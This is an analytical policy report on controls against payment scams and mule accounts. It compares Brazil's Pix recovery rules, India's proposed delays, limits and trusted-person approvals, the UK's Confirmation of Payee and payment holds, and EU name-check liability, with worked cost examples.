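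Two decisions show when banks are liable. In *Recurso Especial 2.052.228* (2023), a caller posing as a bank employee persuaded an elderly customer to raise his transaction limit. The criminal then took out a loan in the customer's name and spent it. The court held the bank liable because it had failed to stop transactions far outside the customer's normal pattern. The customer's actions had helped the criminal, but he was not solely to blame.

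In *Recurso Especial 2.124.423* (2024), a buyer who paid for a vehicle in a fake online auction sued the digital bank that held the fraudster's account. The court ruled for the bank because it had verified the account holder's identity as the rules required. This decision limits how far courts can push banks to keep out mules, because a student who rents out their account has genuine documents and will pass an identity check. To win, a victim would need to show that the bank should have noticed suspicious activity in the account later.

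### Why recovery alone does little to keep out mules

Suppose that 1% of a bank's new customers are mules, and that each receives R$10,000 in scam payments that nobody recovers. A stricter check that catches half of the mules costs R$20 per applicant and prevents an average loss of R$50. If the bank had to refund half of the losses, as in Britain, the check would save it R$25 per applicant, more than the check costs. Under the MED alone, the bank saves nothing on refunds, because the money it returns comes from the mule's balance.

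The bank does save some staff time, because rejecting mules leaves it with fewer claims to review. It may also avoid trouble with the central bank, which can order a firm to follow the Pix rules and fine it daily if it doesn't. The base fine is R$10,000 a day, but it can reach R$200,000 a day for the largest firms and run for up to 60 days, for a maximum of R$12 million. But the central bank imposes these fines for ignoring its orders, so a bank that follows the required procedures does not automatically pay more if it attracts many mules.

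The central bank is developing a risk matrix to identify firms with weak security controls. The matrix could help a great deal if it leads to penalties or lower payment limits for the worst firms. If fraud rates differ between Brazilian firms as much as they did in Britain, the central bank can gain a lot by focusing on a few.

One advantage of recovery without liability is that firms have less reason to deny that a fraud took place. A Brazilian firm pays nothing from its own funds when it accepts a claim, whereas a British receiving firm saves money if the sending firm rejects one. The Brazilian firm may still be reluctant to lose a profitable customer, but few mules are likely to be profitable enough for that to matter.

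The MED probably does more to deter scams by exposing mule accounts than by returning money. Raising recovery from 9% to 25% would cut the scammer's takings on a R$1,000 scam from R$910 to R$750. Under the break-even formula, the scammer would then need a success rate about a fifth higher, which is a small change compared with how much AI can lower the cost of a conversation. Tracing also lets firms mark every confirmed mule on the route. If one scam uses up five accounts instead of one, the scammer has to keep finding new ones, and AI does not make it much easier to recruit real people as mules.

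However, the strictest limits tied to a fraud mark apply only at the firm that confirmed the fraud. Other firms can see the mark and use it to assess risk, but they do not have to turn the person away. A mule blocked by one bank may therefore find a less careful one, especially if the second bank does not pay for the losses.

### India's controls on receiving accounts

India's central bank is considering a limit that would apply before anyone reports a scam. Option 3 in its April 2026 discussion paper would set a ceiling of ₹25 lakh (₹2.5 million, or roughly £20,000) on the money an account can receive in a year. Money above the ceiling would arrive as a provisional credit, which the account holder could not spend while the bank checked it.

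An annual ceiling could catch scams that the MED would miss, because it depends on how much money enters the mule's account and not on whether the victim notices the fraud. The victim of a fake investment fund may not realize what has happened for a year, long after Brazil's 80-day deadline.

But ₹2.5 million is a high limit for most scams. The average "digital arrest" complaint involves about ₹295,000, so one account could receive eight such payments before reaching the limit. At the average for all reported payment fraud, about ₹82,000, it could receive 30. Criminals could also divide the money among more accounts. If they filled each one to the limit, they would need about 92,000 accounts to receive all ₹229 billion of payment fraud reported in 2025. With 2.8 million reported cases that year, they may well already be using more than that.

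The ceiling would therefore mainly affect heavily used mule accounts, but it would also affect honest businesses. A shopkeeper who takes ₹10,000 a day in digital payments would reach it after 250 days. Unless banks identified such customers in advance and gave them a higher limit, the shopkeeper could spend the rest of the year waiting for access to new income. Mules could apply for a higher limit too, so the ceiling's effectiveness would depend on how well applicants are checked.

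MuleHunter.AI, the detection tool built by the Indian central bank's subsidiary, is more selective because it looks for accounts that behave like mules. It can flag an account well below any ceiling, but it will make mistakes. If one account in 1,000 is a mule, a detector that catches 90% of mules and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag about 11 honest customers for every mule it caught. Banks would need to investigate flagged accounts before closing them, which costs money.

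India's small-loss scheme gives a receiving bank little financial reason to investigate, because the bank pays at most a tenth of each loss. It would have more reason to if ignoring a clear warning from the detector counted as negligence and made the bank liable for the whole loss.

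## Checking the payee's name before payment

A payee name check takes place when the payer has entered the payment details but can still cancel. Freezing a mule account comes later and works only if the money is still there. The name check helps the payer see whether the account belongs to the person or company they mean to pay, but not whether that person or company is honest.

### Comparing names and displaying them

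In the British version, called Confirmation of Payee, the payer enters a name, a sort code (which identifies the bank) and an account number. The sending firm passes these to the receiving firm, which compares the name with its own records. The payer then sees one of four results:

- **Match:** the names agree.
- **Close match:** the names differ slightly, perhaps because of a misspelling, and the payer sees the correct one.
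- **No match:** the account is in another name, which the payer does not see.
- **No answer:** the firms could not complete the check, for instance because of a technical fault.

The name check runs when a customer adds a payee or changes a payee's account details, so later payments to the same account bring no new warning. The customer can go ahead with the payment whatever the result of the check.

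Payment apps in Kenya, Brazil and India instead show the name registered under the phone number or other identifier that the payer enters. Kenya's M-Pesa does this through a feature called Hakikisha. Brazil's Pix also shows the firm that holds the account and, for individuals, part of their tax number. In India, UPI apps have had to show the name in the bank's records since mid-2025. Before that, they could show a nickname the payer had saved or a name stored in a QR code, which a scammer could choose.

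When firms compare the name the payer enters with the name on the account, software detects a mismatch. If the system only shows the payer the account name, the payer has to spot the mismatch, and someone in a hurry may tap past an unexpected name. But showing the name helps when the payer doesn't know the registered name, as with a market trader whose stall has a different name from their account. It also avoids false alarms over misspellings.

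### What a name check can stop

Suppose a criminal breaks into Harrow Roofing Ltd's email and changes the account number on a customer's invoice to that of a money mule called Daniel Price. The customer types "Harrow Roofing", sees "no match" and calls the company, which knows nothing about a new account. A system that displays the account holder's name instead would show "Daniel Price", which should also look odd to someone expecting a company. Name checks work best against this kind of fraud because the victim has a real payee in mind and can ask them about the discrepancy. A careful criminal could still open an account in the name of Price Services Ltd and email the customer that Harrow now collects payments through it.

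In a "safe account" scam, the customer believes the new account is in their own name. If they type that name, the check returns "no match", and a system that displays the account holder's name would show a stranger's. But the criminal is usually still on the phone. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that British banks told the regulator that scammers often explain a mismatch by saying the account is too new to appear in the system. The caller can also tell the customer to enter the mule's name, perhaps describing him as the official in charge of the case, and the check will then return a match. If the lie works once, the customer may make several payments, because the check does not run again for a payee they have already added.

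An investment scam can pass either version without any coaching. If criminals open an account for Crestvale Capital Ltd and advertise a fund called Crestvale Capital, the name matches because the victim is paying the company they intended to pay. Victims who first send money to their own account at a crypto exchange also see a correct match. The check may even help criminals, some of whom use the extra confidence a match provides to persuade victims, according to The Independent's *Fraudsters trying to convince people to ignore ‘no match’ bank transfer warnings*.

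According to the regulator, the check can affect four of the eight types of APP scam: bank or police impersonation, other impersonation, altered invoices and fake chief executives. The share of British APP losses from these redirection scams has more than halved since 2020. The check may have contributed to that fall, but most losses now come from scams in which the payee's name usually matches the account.

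Checking the payee's name makes scams harder to carry out, even when criminals can persuade victims to ignore a mismatch. A criminal can no longer use any mule account with any story, and needs either an account whose name fits the story or a caller who can explain why it doesn't. AI makes the explanation easier to produce, but it helps less with getting a company account in the right name.

### Evidence from Britain and the Netherlands

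Name checks have clearly reduced accidental payments to the wrong account. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) reports that these fell by between a quarter and a third, as a share of Faster Payments, from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021. The regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) repeats Pay.UK's figure that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen 59% since the check was launched. Neither comparison has a control group, but the decline began in early 2020, when the first banks introduced the check, and someone who has mistyped an account number has every reason to correct it when the check shows a mismatch.

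The evidence on scams is weaker. For its 2021 study, the regulator collected quarterly data from Britain's six largest banking groups for July 2019 to December 2020. Scams of the four relevant types kept rising as a share of payments, even after the check became widespread at these banks in mid-2020. The pandemic makes this hard to interpret, because fraud was growing anyway and many people were isolated at home. The banks also introduced the check at different times, and it did not cover payees customers had added earlier. The regulator thinks scams would have risen more without the check, which is plausible, but its data cannot show how much more.

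Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, the relevant scams fell at receiving firms that offered the check and rose at those that didn't. *IBAN-name check* (2023), a paper by the consulting firm Strategy& with the Austrian and German central banks and an industry association, puts the fall at more than 10% by value and the rise at more than 60%. Firms without the check ended up receiving more of these scams than the six largest groups, despite handling far fewer payments. Two quarters are a short period, but the pattern suggests that criminals avoided firms that offered the check.

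Strategy& concludes that the check "effectively reduced" British fraud. The regulator's data do not support so strong a claim, because the six groups' customers were still losing a growing share of their payments to these scams. The results are better evidence that fraud moved between banks than that total fraud fell. Fraud should now be harder to displace within Britain, because nearly all Faster Payments come from firms that offer the check. Pay.UK says losses to some types of fraud have fallen by 20% to 40% since the launch, but the regulator's 2026 paper does not identify those types or explain how Pay.UK separated the effect of the check from the effects of better detection and the refund rule.

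In the Netherlands, fraudulent domestic transfers reportedly fell by 81% after banks introduced name checks. Strategy& takes this figure from a question in the European Parliament, which also mentioned a "massive increase" in fraudulent transfers to accounts in other European countries. If all the missing domestic fraud had moved to accounts abroad, victims would be no better off, and the figure doesn't show how much of it did. One Dutch bank told Strategy& that invoice fraud, the type of scam the check should stop, had fallen significantly within the country.

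Elsewhere, the evidence is more opinion than measurement. The nine banks that Strategy& interviewed in six European countries generally expected the check to improve customers' confidence more than it reduced fraud. Companies selling the service were more optimistic. The Reserve Bank of India reports that India already has name look-up facilities, yet victims still authorize the payment in most of the country's payment fraud. This shows that criminals have found ways around the look-ups, though the look-ups may have stopped other scams. The US Federal Reserve introduced its own name verification tool only in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026).

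### False mismatches and warning fatigue

Most mismatches are innocent. The payer may have badly misspelled the name, entered only one holder's name for a joint account, or named someone who manages the account for a relative. Strategy& found that "no match" made up 0.5% to 14% of results, depending on the provider and region. Some of the variation comes from record-keeping and different definitions of a close match, so a country can reduce false alarms without making the check less strict about real discrepancies.

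The British regulator cites an estimate from Form3, a payment technology company, that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the payee's name doesn't match. If one matching payment in 10,000 is a scam, one mismatched payment in 400 would be, and a customer could safely ignore a mismatch 399 times out of 400. Payments to new payees are riskier than average, so the true odds are probably worse, but even if both rates were ten times higher, 39 out of 40 mismatches would be harmless.

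People who keep seeing harmless mismatches learn to ignore them. The regulator's 2021 paper calls this "click fatigue" when it also involves too many screens. Many victims pay even after seeing a correct warning. Strategy& reports that more than a quarter of relevant scam attempts in Britain "still succeeded" after a "no match". The underlying data cover only scams that victims completed, so this is probably the share of successful scams in which the victim had seen a mismatch, not the chance that a mismatched attempt succeeds.

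Name-check warnings accounted for a quarter of abandoned payments at four members of Britain's voluntary refund code, according to a review that the regulator cites. Nobody knows how many of those payments were scams, because customers who back out rarely learn whether they avoided one. Some were surely honest payments with the name entered wrongly. A randomized trial of different messages could show which wording stops scams without deterring honest payers. Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* recommends such trials for fraud warnings in general.

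Banks can also use a mismatch as one signal among several. A mismatch on a £40 payment to a plumber may need only a short message, while one on a £9,000 payment that empties a pensioner's account could justify a phone call. India's central bank is developing a prototype that would give the sending bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment. A score based on the account's behavior could flag Crestvale Capital even though its name matches the account.

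### Who pays when the check is missing or wrong

In Britain, the sending and receiving firms split an APP scam refund equally, even if the name check was missing or mistaken. Since 9 October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required payment firms in the euro area to offer the check free for both instant and ordinary euro transfers. If a firm fails in this duty and the money goes to the wrong recipient as a result, the payer's firm must refund the payment. It can then recover the cost from the receiving firm if that firm was at fault.

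The table applies both sets of rules to a consumer who pays a fraudulently altered invoice.

| What happened | Britain | Euro area, under the name-check law |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's bank did not run the check | Refund, which the two firms split | Full refund from the payer's bank |
| The receiving bank wrongly reported a match | Refund, which the two firms split | Full refund from the payer's bank, which can claim the money from the receiving bank |
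| The payer saw "no match" and paid anyway | Refund, unless the payer was grossly negligent | No refund |

A British consumer who ignores a mismatch should rarely lose the refund, because a message saying only that two names differ is not specific enough to count as a warning under the standard of caution. The bank would have a stronger case for refusing if it had also called the customer and explained that the payment looked like invoice fraud. In the euro area, a bank meets its duty under the name-check law once it has reported the mismatch correctly and warned the customer about the consequences of going ahead, so a customer who then pays gets no refund under that law. A victim of investment fraud who sees a correct match gets no refund under it either, because the check worked.

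The EU rule is narrow, but it gives firms a strong incentive to run the check properly. It is a negligence rule under which due care is easy to define and can be checked against records. The firm at fault bears the whole loss, whereas splitting the loss would weaken its incentive. However, the rule gives firms no reason to do more for a customer who is about to ignore a mismatch.

Britain relies on direct orders and fines instead. By 2022, 22 payment firms had joined the scheme voluntarily, but others told the regulator that they could not get funding for it without an order. Receiving firms had especially little incentive to join, because answering name-check requests protects other firms' customers and, before October 2024, receiving firms seldom had to contribute to refunds. Around 180 of about 250 firms in the last group ordered to join met their October 2024 deadline, and only four still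 had no system a year later, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025). In July 2026, the regulator proposed removing the order's expiry date of 1 November 2026, partly because new firms might otherwise choose not to offer the check.

In February 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK £3.78 million, reduced from £5.4 million because the bank settled early. According to the regulator's *Decision Notice* (2026), the bank had answered other firms' requests to check payees' names since October 2022 but did not send requests for its own customers by the deadline of 31 October 2023. Its main digital service lacked the check until February 2024, and its platform for larger businesses lacked it until January 2025, apart from a few weeks. During that time, customers sent about £6.9 billion to 1.14 million new payees without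 the required check. The bank blamed an outdated business platform and a computer failure. The regulator found that the bank had not acted deliberately or recklessly, but could have avoided the delays and had reported them late.

The regulator fined the bank for failing to provide the check and exposing customers to risk, and did not have to show how much customers had lost. At the average loss rate on Faster Payments in 2023, £6.9 billion of payments would include about £1.2 million of scams. The true figure could be several times higher because new payees are riskier than average, but the check would have prevented only part of those losses. The bank spent about £7.5 million introducing the check, so liability for refunds alone might have given it little reason to hurry, although the check will go on preventing losses for years.

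Consumers who fell for scams during the delay could claim refunds, first under the voluntary code if they met its criteria, and later under the mandatory rule. Larger businesses mostly had no right to a refund and also waited longest for the name check, and they are frequent targets of invoice scams, the type it is best at stopping. Customers who paid the wrong account by mistake had to rely on the bank's best efforts to recover the money.

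### Privacy and M-Pesa's masked numbers

A system that displays the payee's name lets anyone look up who owns a phone number. A criminal can enter a number, read the name, cancel the payment and then call the owner by name, which makes it more convincing when the criminal pretends to work for a bank. Pix restricts repeated look-ups to make this harder to do in bulk. A system that compares the name the payer enters with the account holder's name reveals less, because the criminal has to guess the name first, although a close guess reveals the exact one.

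M-Pesa has also exposed the sender's phone number to the recipient. In 2026, Kenya's central bank allowed Safaricom to hide part of the number in payments between individuals, according to RegTech Africa's *How M-Pesa’s Number Masking Update Could Curb Fraud in Kenya*. A recipient who wants the full number has to request it, and the sender can refuse. Shops using M-Pesa's merchant services will no longer see the customer's full name or number. Criminals have collected numbers from such payments to impersonate Safaricom or a bank, so masking removes one easy source of targets. They can still get numbers from data breaches and earlier scams.

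Masking phone numbers should not weaken Hakikisha, because the sender already has the recipient's number and needs to see only the name. It does make it harder for recipients to verify a sender. Suppose a woman receives KSh 2,000 and then a call from a man who says he sent it by mistake, as in Brazil's "wrong Pix" scam. Before masking, she could check his full number against the one in the payment message, but now she can check only the visible digits. Safaricom can still see both accounts in full, so she can ask it to return the original payment.

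## Delays, limits and second approvals

A payee name check does little against a scam in which the name matches the account. Friction, meaning any delay, limit, warning or extra approval that makes a payment slower or harder, can interrupt those scams too. It gives the victim time away from the scammer's pressure and the payment firm time to investigate. But it also slows legitimate payments, which vastly outnumber scams.

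### How friction interrupts a scam

Suppose a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a customer to move £9,000 to a "safe account". The table shows how several measures could stop the payment and how the caller might respond.

| Measure | How it can stop the payment | How the scammer can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The customer starts to doubt the story | Tells the customer to expect the warning |
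| Call from bank staff | An employee recognizes the story | Gives the customer false answers to repeat |
| Delay | The customer calms down or asks someone for advice | Keeps the customer on the phone |
| Value limit | The customer can lose only part of the money at once | Spreads the payments over several days |
| Trusted-person approval | Someone outside the conversation has to agree | Moves to a type of payment that needs no approval |
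| Stop switch | The bank blocks all further payments from the account | Persuades the customer to turn it off |

Warnings are the cheapest of these measures and the easiest for a scammer to prepare for, since the scammer can find out the wording in advance. A call from bank staff is harder to prepare for because the employee can follow up on a strange answer, but it still fails if the customer believes that bank employees are the thieves. If a trusted person must also approve the payment, the scammer has to deceive someone they may never have spoken to, although a son, for example, may approve a payment simply because his mother sounds sure of it.

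A delay can stop a scam even if the victim still believes the scammer. Within an hour, another victim may report the same mule account, or the receiving firm may reply that the account is only a week old. The money is still at the sending firm, which matters because little of it usually comes back once it has left.

A short delay does little against romance and investment scams, but a value limit may work better. With a daily limit of £1,000, a victim would need 15 days to send £14,900, the average British investment scam loss, which would give the bank or a relative more chances to notice.

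### Why most alarms are false

Because scams are rare, even a good detector flags many more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 100 of a million payments are scams, and a detector catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. It catches 80 scams and flags 9,999 genuine payments, or about 125 for every scam caught.

The ratio improves if the bank checks only riskier payments. The second column below assumes that half of the scams are among 20,000 large payments to new payees, and that a call to the customer costs the bank £6.

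| | All payments | Large payments to new payees |
|---|---|---|
| Payments checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Scams among them | 100 | 50 |
| Scams caught | 80 | 40 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 9,999 | 200 |
| Genuine payments flagged per scam caught | 125 | 5 |
| Cost of calls per scam caught | £756 | £36 |

The average scam payment over Faster Payments in 2025 was about £950. If half the victims ignored the call and paid anyway, checking every payment would cost about £1,510 per scam stopped, more than it saved. Checking only the riskier payments would cost £72 per scam stopped, but it would miss scams outside that group, including most purchase scams. The detector might also make more mistakes among large payments to new payees, because honest payments of this kind look more like scams.

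Firms can also match the friction to the risk. A bank could show a short message for most flagged payments, delay the more suspicious ones and call customers only about those most likely to be scams. A blanket delay needs no detector and misses no scams within its scope, but it also holds up every honest payment. If it applied to all million payments in the example, it would delay 9,999 honest payments for each scam payment.

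### India's proposed one-hour delay

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay on all transfers of ₹10,000 (about £80) or more. The bank would provisionally debit the customer's account at the start of the hour, and the customer could cancel for any reason before it ended. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the customer to confirm, but it would have to send the money if the customer still wanted to pay.

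The delay would apply to transfers by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt. Banks and payment companies already check merchants before accepting them. Exempting merchant payments would spare shops and their customers a lot of trouble, but make merchant accounts more valuable to scammers.

Transfers above ₹10,000 account for about 45% of the fraud cases reported to India's cybercrime portal and 98.5% of the money. If those shares hold for 2025, the average loss was about ₹179,000 above the threshold and ₹2,200 below it. The threshold therefore covers nearly all the money at risk and exempts small everyday payments. It would not help most victims of small scams, which AI could make more common.

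Because the threshold applies to each payment, a scammer could avoid the delay by asking for ₹179,000 in 18 payments of just under ₹10,000. A bank should be able to spot 18 payments to the same new payee in one afternoon, but the proposal would not require it to delay them. Applying the threshold to the total sent to a new payee in a day would close this gap.

Whitelisting would create a larger gap. Customers could exempt an urgent payment from the delay, or exempt a payee from all future delays. Someone who pays the same landlord every month should not have to wait each time, but a scammer can tell the victim to whitelist the mule. The discussion paper acknowledges this risk. It proposes a 24-hour wait before a customer can change their trusted person, but no wait for whitelisting a payee. A wait for whitelisting would let people exempt their landlord in advance without letting a caller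 remove the delay during a scam.

The central bank could also have placed the delay at the receiving bank, or at both banks. It preferred the sending bank because the victim makes the decision there, and because a delay at only one bank would be easier to set up. A delay at the receiving bank would protect customers who had bypassed the one at the sending bank, but honest recipients might have to wait for money that the sender had already approved.

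If the delay cut losses above the threshold by a tenth, it would save about ₹23 billion a year. If it held up a billion honest transfers a year, a number chosen only for illustration, it would be worthwhile only if each wait cost people less than ₹23 on average. Many people would accept less than ₹23 to wait an hour when paying a friend back, but not when paying a hospital deposit. The ₹23 billion is an upper estimate of the saving from a 10% cut, because the portal's figures include card fraud and other payments outside the proposal.

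### Trusted people and stop switches

The same discussion paper proposed that people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities should need a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000. They could opt out after a 24-hour wait, once the bank had explained the risks. Other customers could choose to join. Relatively few payments would require approval, but transfers above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud.

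Making a second approval compulsory would have treated many capable people as if they could not manage their money. A trusted person can also be the one exploiting the customer, and telling them about every large payment gives them more information to use. Ireland has a weaker arrangement, in which a bank that suspects fraud can contact a person the customer has nominated, but that person cannot block a payment. This leaves the customer in control, so a determined victim can still pay.

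On 23 November 2026, the RBI published draft rules that take a more voluntary approach. The RBI dropped the mandatory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Objections listed in the earlier discussion paper may have contributed to the decision: banks would have to rebuild parts of their systems, customers might not understand why only some payments were slow, and a delay conflicts with the purpose of an instant payment system.

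The draft instead lets any customer nominate a trusted adult and choose the amount above which that person must approve a transfer. According to IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026), the bank would send the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name, account number and phone number, and any note the customer wrote. It would reject the payment if the trusted person refused or did not answer within an hour. The trusted person would gain no access to the account and take on no liability.

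Rejecting a payment unless the trusted person approves it means that a scammer gains nothing by calling when that person is asleep. A 24-hour wait before changes take effect makes it harder for a scammer to have the victim nominate an accomplice. But default rejection also prevents an honest customer from making a large transfer on a day when the trusted person is on a long flight.

The arrangement excludes UPI, so a scammer could tell the victim to pay through a UPI app instead of by bank transfer. UPI's transfer limits would slow the theft of a large sum, but many scams are small enough to fall within them. Participation is another weakness, because people who think they would never fall for a scam have little reason to nominate anyone.

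Customers could also set their own limits per payment, recipient, payment channel and day. *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a customer who sets a daily limit of ₹20,000 for one recipient and then cannot send that person more, even if the bank normally allows it. Unlike the threshold for the abandoned delay, a daily limit counts payments together, so splitting a transfer does not avoid it. Digital payments would be off by default on new accounts, and banks would limit transfers for the first 24 hours after a customer turned digital payments on.

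The draft's stop switch would let a customer block all the payments they normally initiate themselves. It would also prevent anyone from setting up new recurring payments or adding the account to a new UPI app. Existing recurring payments, loan instalments and incoming money would continue. Singapore already has such a switch, and some Australian banks offer one.

A stop switch is most useful when a thief has the customer's password or phone. It adds less protection against an APP scam, because a victim who realizes it's a scam will stop paying anyway. It could help people who switch off payments from their savings before anyone contacts them, but a deceived customer can pass the bank's identity check and switch payments back on. According to MK, in *RBI draft*, turning the switch off requires authentication at least as strong as turning it on. A mandatory wait would protect deceived customers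 better than another password.

### When Indian banks could be liable

The draft also widens the definition of bank negligence to cover any act or omission that "results in or contributes to" a fraudulent transaction. Examples include failing to enforce a limit the customer has set, send required alerts or act promptly on a fraud report. The definition also covers system failures and employees who help the criminals.

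Suppose a customer has set a daily limit of ₹20,000, but a fault lets her send ₹200,000 to a fake investment fund. India's June rules generally exclude customers who were tricked into paying, but she could argue that the bank's negligence makes the payment unauthorized and that the bank must refund at least the ₹180,000 above her limit. The wider definition strengthens that argument.

A bank that offers every required control and sends the money at once would probably owe her nothing if she had never set a limit. The draft gives customers tools but leaves most decisions to them. Business Standard's editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must also detect unusual payments and freeze funds quickly, because customer controls cannot prevent every fraud. This argument applies especially well to APP scams, because the scammer can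 tell the customer how to use the controls.

Most of the draft would take effect on 1 July 2027, but the wider definition of negligence would apply from 1 January 2027. The earlier date should matter mainly for duties such as verification, alerts and responding to reports, because a bank could hardly be negligent for failing to offer a stop switch six months before it was required. The draft exempts several types of smaller bank, including regional rural banks, and is open for comment until 14 December 2026. The central bank has separately issued final rules for temporarily holding money or accounts linked to suspected fraud, which also take effect on 1 July 2027, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

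### Britain's power to hold suspicious payments

British law lets payment firms delay individual payments they suspect are fraudulent. Under the draft of *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), a firm has until the end of the business day after it receives an order to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If it does, it can hold the payment while it contacts the customer or others who may have useful information. The hold must be no longer than necessary and end by the close of the fourth business day after the firm received the order.

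This hold can last longer than 72 hours, although people often call it a 72-hour hold. HM Treasury explains that firms normally have until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, and the new power adds up to 72 hours to that limit. If a customer orders a payment on a Friday morning, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its grounds for the delay and can hold the money until the end of Thursday. A public holiday would extend the hold further.

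Firms cannot routinely use the whole period. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* explains that a firm must send the money as soon as its inquiries show that it should. The firm must also tell the customer about the hold, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do by the end of the business day after the order, unless the law forbids it. That exception prevents a firm from alerting someone under investigation.

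The need for reasonable grounds limits how firms can use automated alerts. In the base-rate example, more than 99% of the payments the detector flagged were genuine, so such an alert alone would probably be weak grounds for a four-day hold. But a bank could use the time it already has to look for more evidence. The grounds become much stronger if the receiving account opened last week and the customer says a "police officer" is on the other line.

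The FCA notes in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that the law allows firms to hold payments but does not require them to, and that the government introduced this power to support the refund requirement. The power gives firms time to stop scams, which the refund requirement gives them a financial reason to do.

Honest customers can lose money when a hold makes them miss a deadline. According to the law firm TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*, British payment firms are liable for any charges and interest a customer incurs because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through. If a held payment makes someone late with a credit card bill, the bank must cover the late fee. But delays can cause other kinds of harm, and someone who misses the chance to buy a used car while the bank investigates may have nothing to claim.

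### Pix limits and Singapore's cooling-off periods

Brazil's central bank sets limits on Pix transfers that apply whether or not a payment looks suspicious. By default, individuals can send one another no more than R$1,000 at night. The central bank introduced this rule in 2021 after criminals began kidnapping people and forcing them to transfer money. Customers can lower their limit immediately, but if they ask for a higher one, their bank must wait at least 24 hours before raising it.

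The 24-hour wait matters as much as the limit. A scammer who wants R$20,000 at 11 p.m. has to keep the victim convinced until the following night or start again during the day. Most honest customers would never notice the limit, since most Pix payments are small. A scammer can avoid the night-time limit by calling in the morning, so it protects better against kidnappers, who do not want to hold someone until the banks' daytime limits apply.

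Since November 2024, Pix customers have been limited to R$200 per payment and R$1,000 per day when they use a phone or computer they have not registered with their bank. The limit makes a stolen password less useful, but it should have little effect on APP scams, because the deceived customer normally pays from their usual phone.

According to the Reserve Bank of India, Singapore's rules impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or starts a first transfer to a new payee. During this period, the bank may block or limit outgoing payments. The first two triggers mainly protect against account takeover. The new-payee trigger would affect APP scams more, because nearly all of them require the victim to pay an unfamiliar account.

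A twelve-hour delay gives most victims time to sleep on a decision or speak to their family, which a one-hour delay may not, but it is also much more annoying for someone paying a plumber for the first time. Cooling-off periods are easier to justify for large payments to new payees than for all first payments, since the same delay protects more money. Sweden's banking association announced a package in 2024 that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusual payments, but each bank designs its own version.

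### Evidence on warnings and delays

No country discussed here appears to have published a randomized trial of payment delays, so their effect on scams is hard to estimate. India's 98.5% figure measures how much of the money a delay would apply to, but not how many victims would change their minds during it.

The British government predicted that the power to hold payments would bring a net benefit of £87.7 million, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024). Businesses would receive £86.3 million of this, presumably because payment firms would have fewer refunds to pay. The committee reviews the government's estimates of what new rules cost businesses, and it rated only those costs and the effects on small firms. On another official measure, the government's estimate of the saving to business fell from £165.7 million to £46.5 million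 between its initial and final versions. The power's effect is hard to separate from that of the refund rule, because the rule started only three weeks earlier.

Evidence from bank branches supports human intervention more directly. UK Finance says police call-outs under the Banking Protocol saved £58.8 million in 2025, about a tenth of that year's APP losses. The actual saving could be smaller, because some customers might have backed out without the police and others may have paid the scammer later through an app. The result may also not apply to phone calls, because a scammer can explain away a call more easily than a police officer standing next to the customer.

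Warnings have clearer limits, since customers tend to ignore name mismatches. Counting abandoned payments can also make a bad warning look effective, because a warning that scared off every customer would stop all scams along with all legitimate payments.

A useful trial would randomly assign suspicious payments to a specific warning, a one-hour delay or a call from staff. The bank would compare how much money customers in each group reported losing over the next six months, including through other payment types. It would also count legitimate payments that customers abandoned or that arrived too late. Every group would receive some form of protection.

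### How refund liability changes the amount of friction

A bank decides whether to hold a payment by comparing its own costs with its expected savings. Suppose a customer wants to send £5,000 and, if the payment is a scam, a hold would stop it half the time. The hold costs the bank £10 in staff time and the customer £30 in inconvenience and charges. For society, the hold is worthwhile if the chance of a scam is above 1.6%, because 1.6% × 50% × £5,000 = £40, the combined cost. If the bank ignores the customer's £30, its decision depends on its own £10 cost and its share of the loss.

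| Share of the loss the sending bank bears | Scam risk above which it holds the payment |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4% |
| Half | 0.8% |
| One-tenth | 4% |
| None | It never does |

In this example, a bank with full liability holds too many payments because it saves money on refunds while honest customers bear most of the cost of waiting. Splitting the loss equally reduces the problem, but the bank still holds payments with a risk between 0.8% and 1.6%. A bank that bears only a tenth of the loss, as Indian banks do for many small covered losses, holds too few payments.

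Britain's rule on charges and interest corrects some of this. If the customer's £30 were all charges that the bank had to repay, a bank with full liability would hold payments with a fraud risk above 1.6%, which is the correct threshold. A bank that bore half the loss would hold only those above 3.2%, which is too high. The best combination depends on how much of the harm from a delay a customer can claim back. In practice, that is probably well under half.

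Delays can also hurt a bank's reputation, because customers notice them at once, while few will ever notice that their bank is good at stopping scams. A bank with no liability may therefore lose customers to a faster rival if it adds friction on its own. A rule that applies to every bank removes this disadvantage, which is one reason for a regulator to set minimum limits or delays where banks do not pay refunds.

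Liability rules affect what kind of friction banks add to payments, as well as how much. Under India's June rules, a customer who ignores a specific, clear warning is negligent, so a warning can protect the bank from a claim even if it does not stop the payment. A British bank can refuse a refund for negligence only if it proves the negligence was gross, so it gains more from a measure that stops the scam, such as a phone call or a hold, than from one that only provides evidence against the customer.

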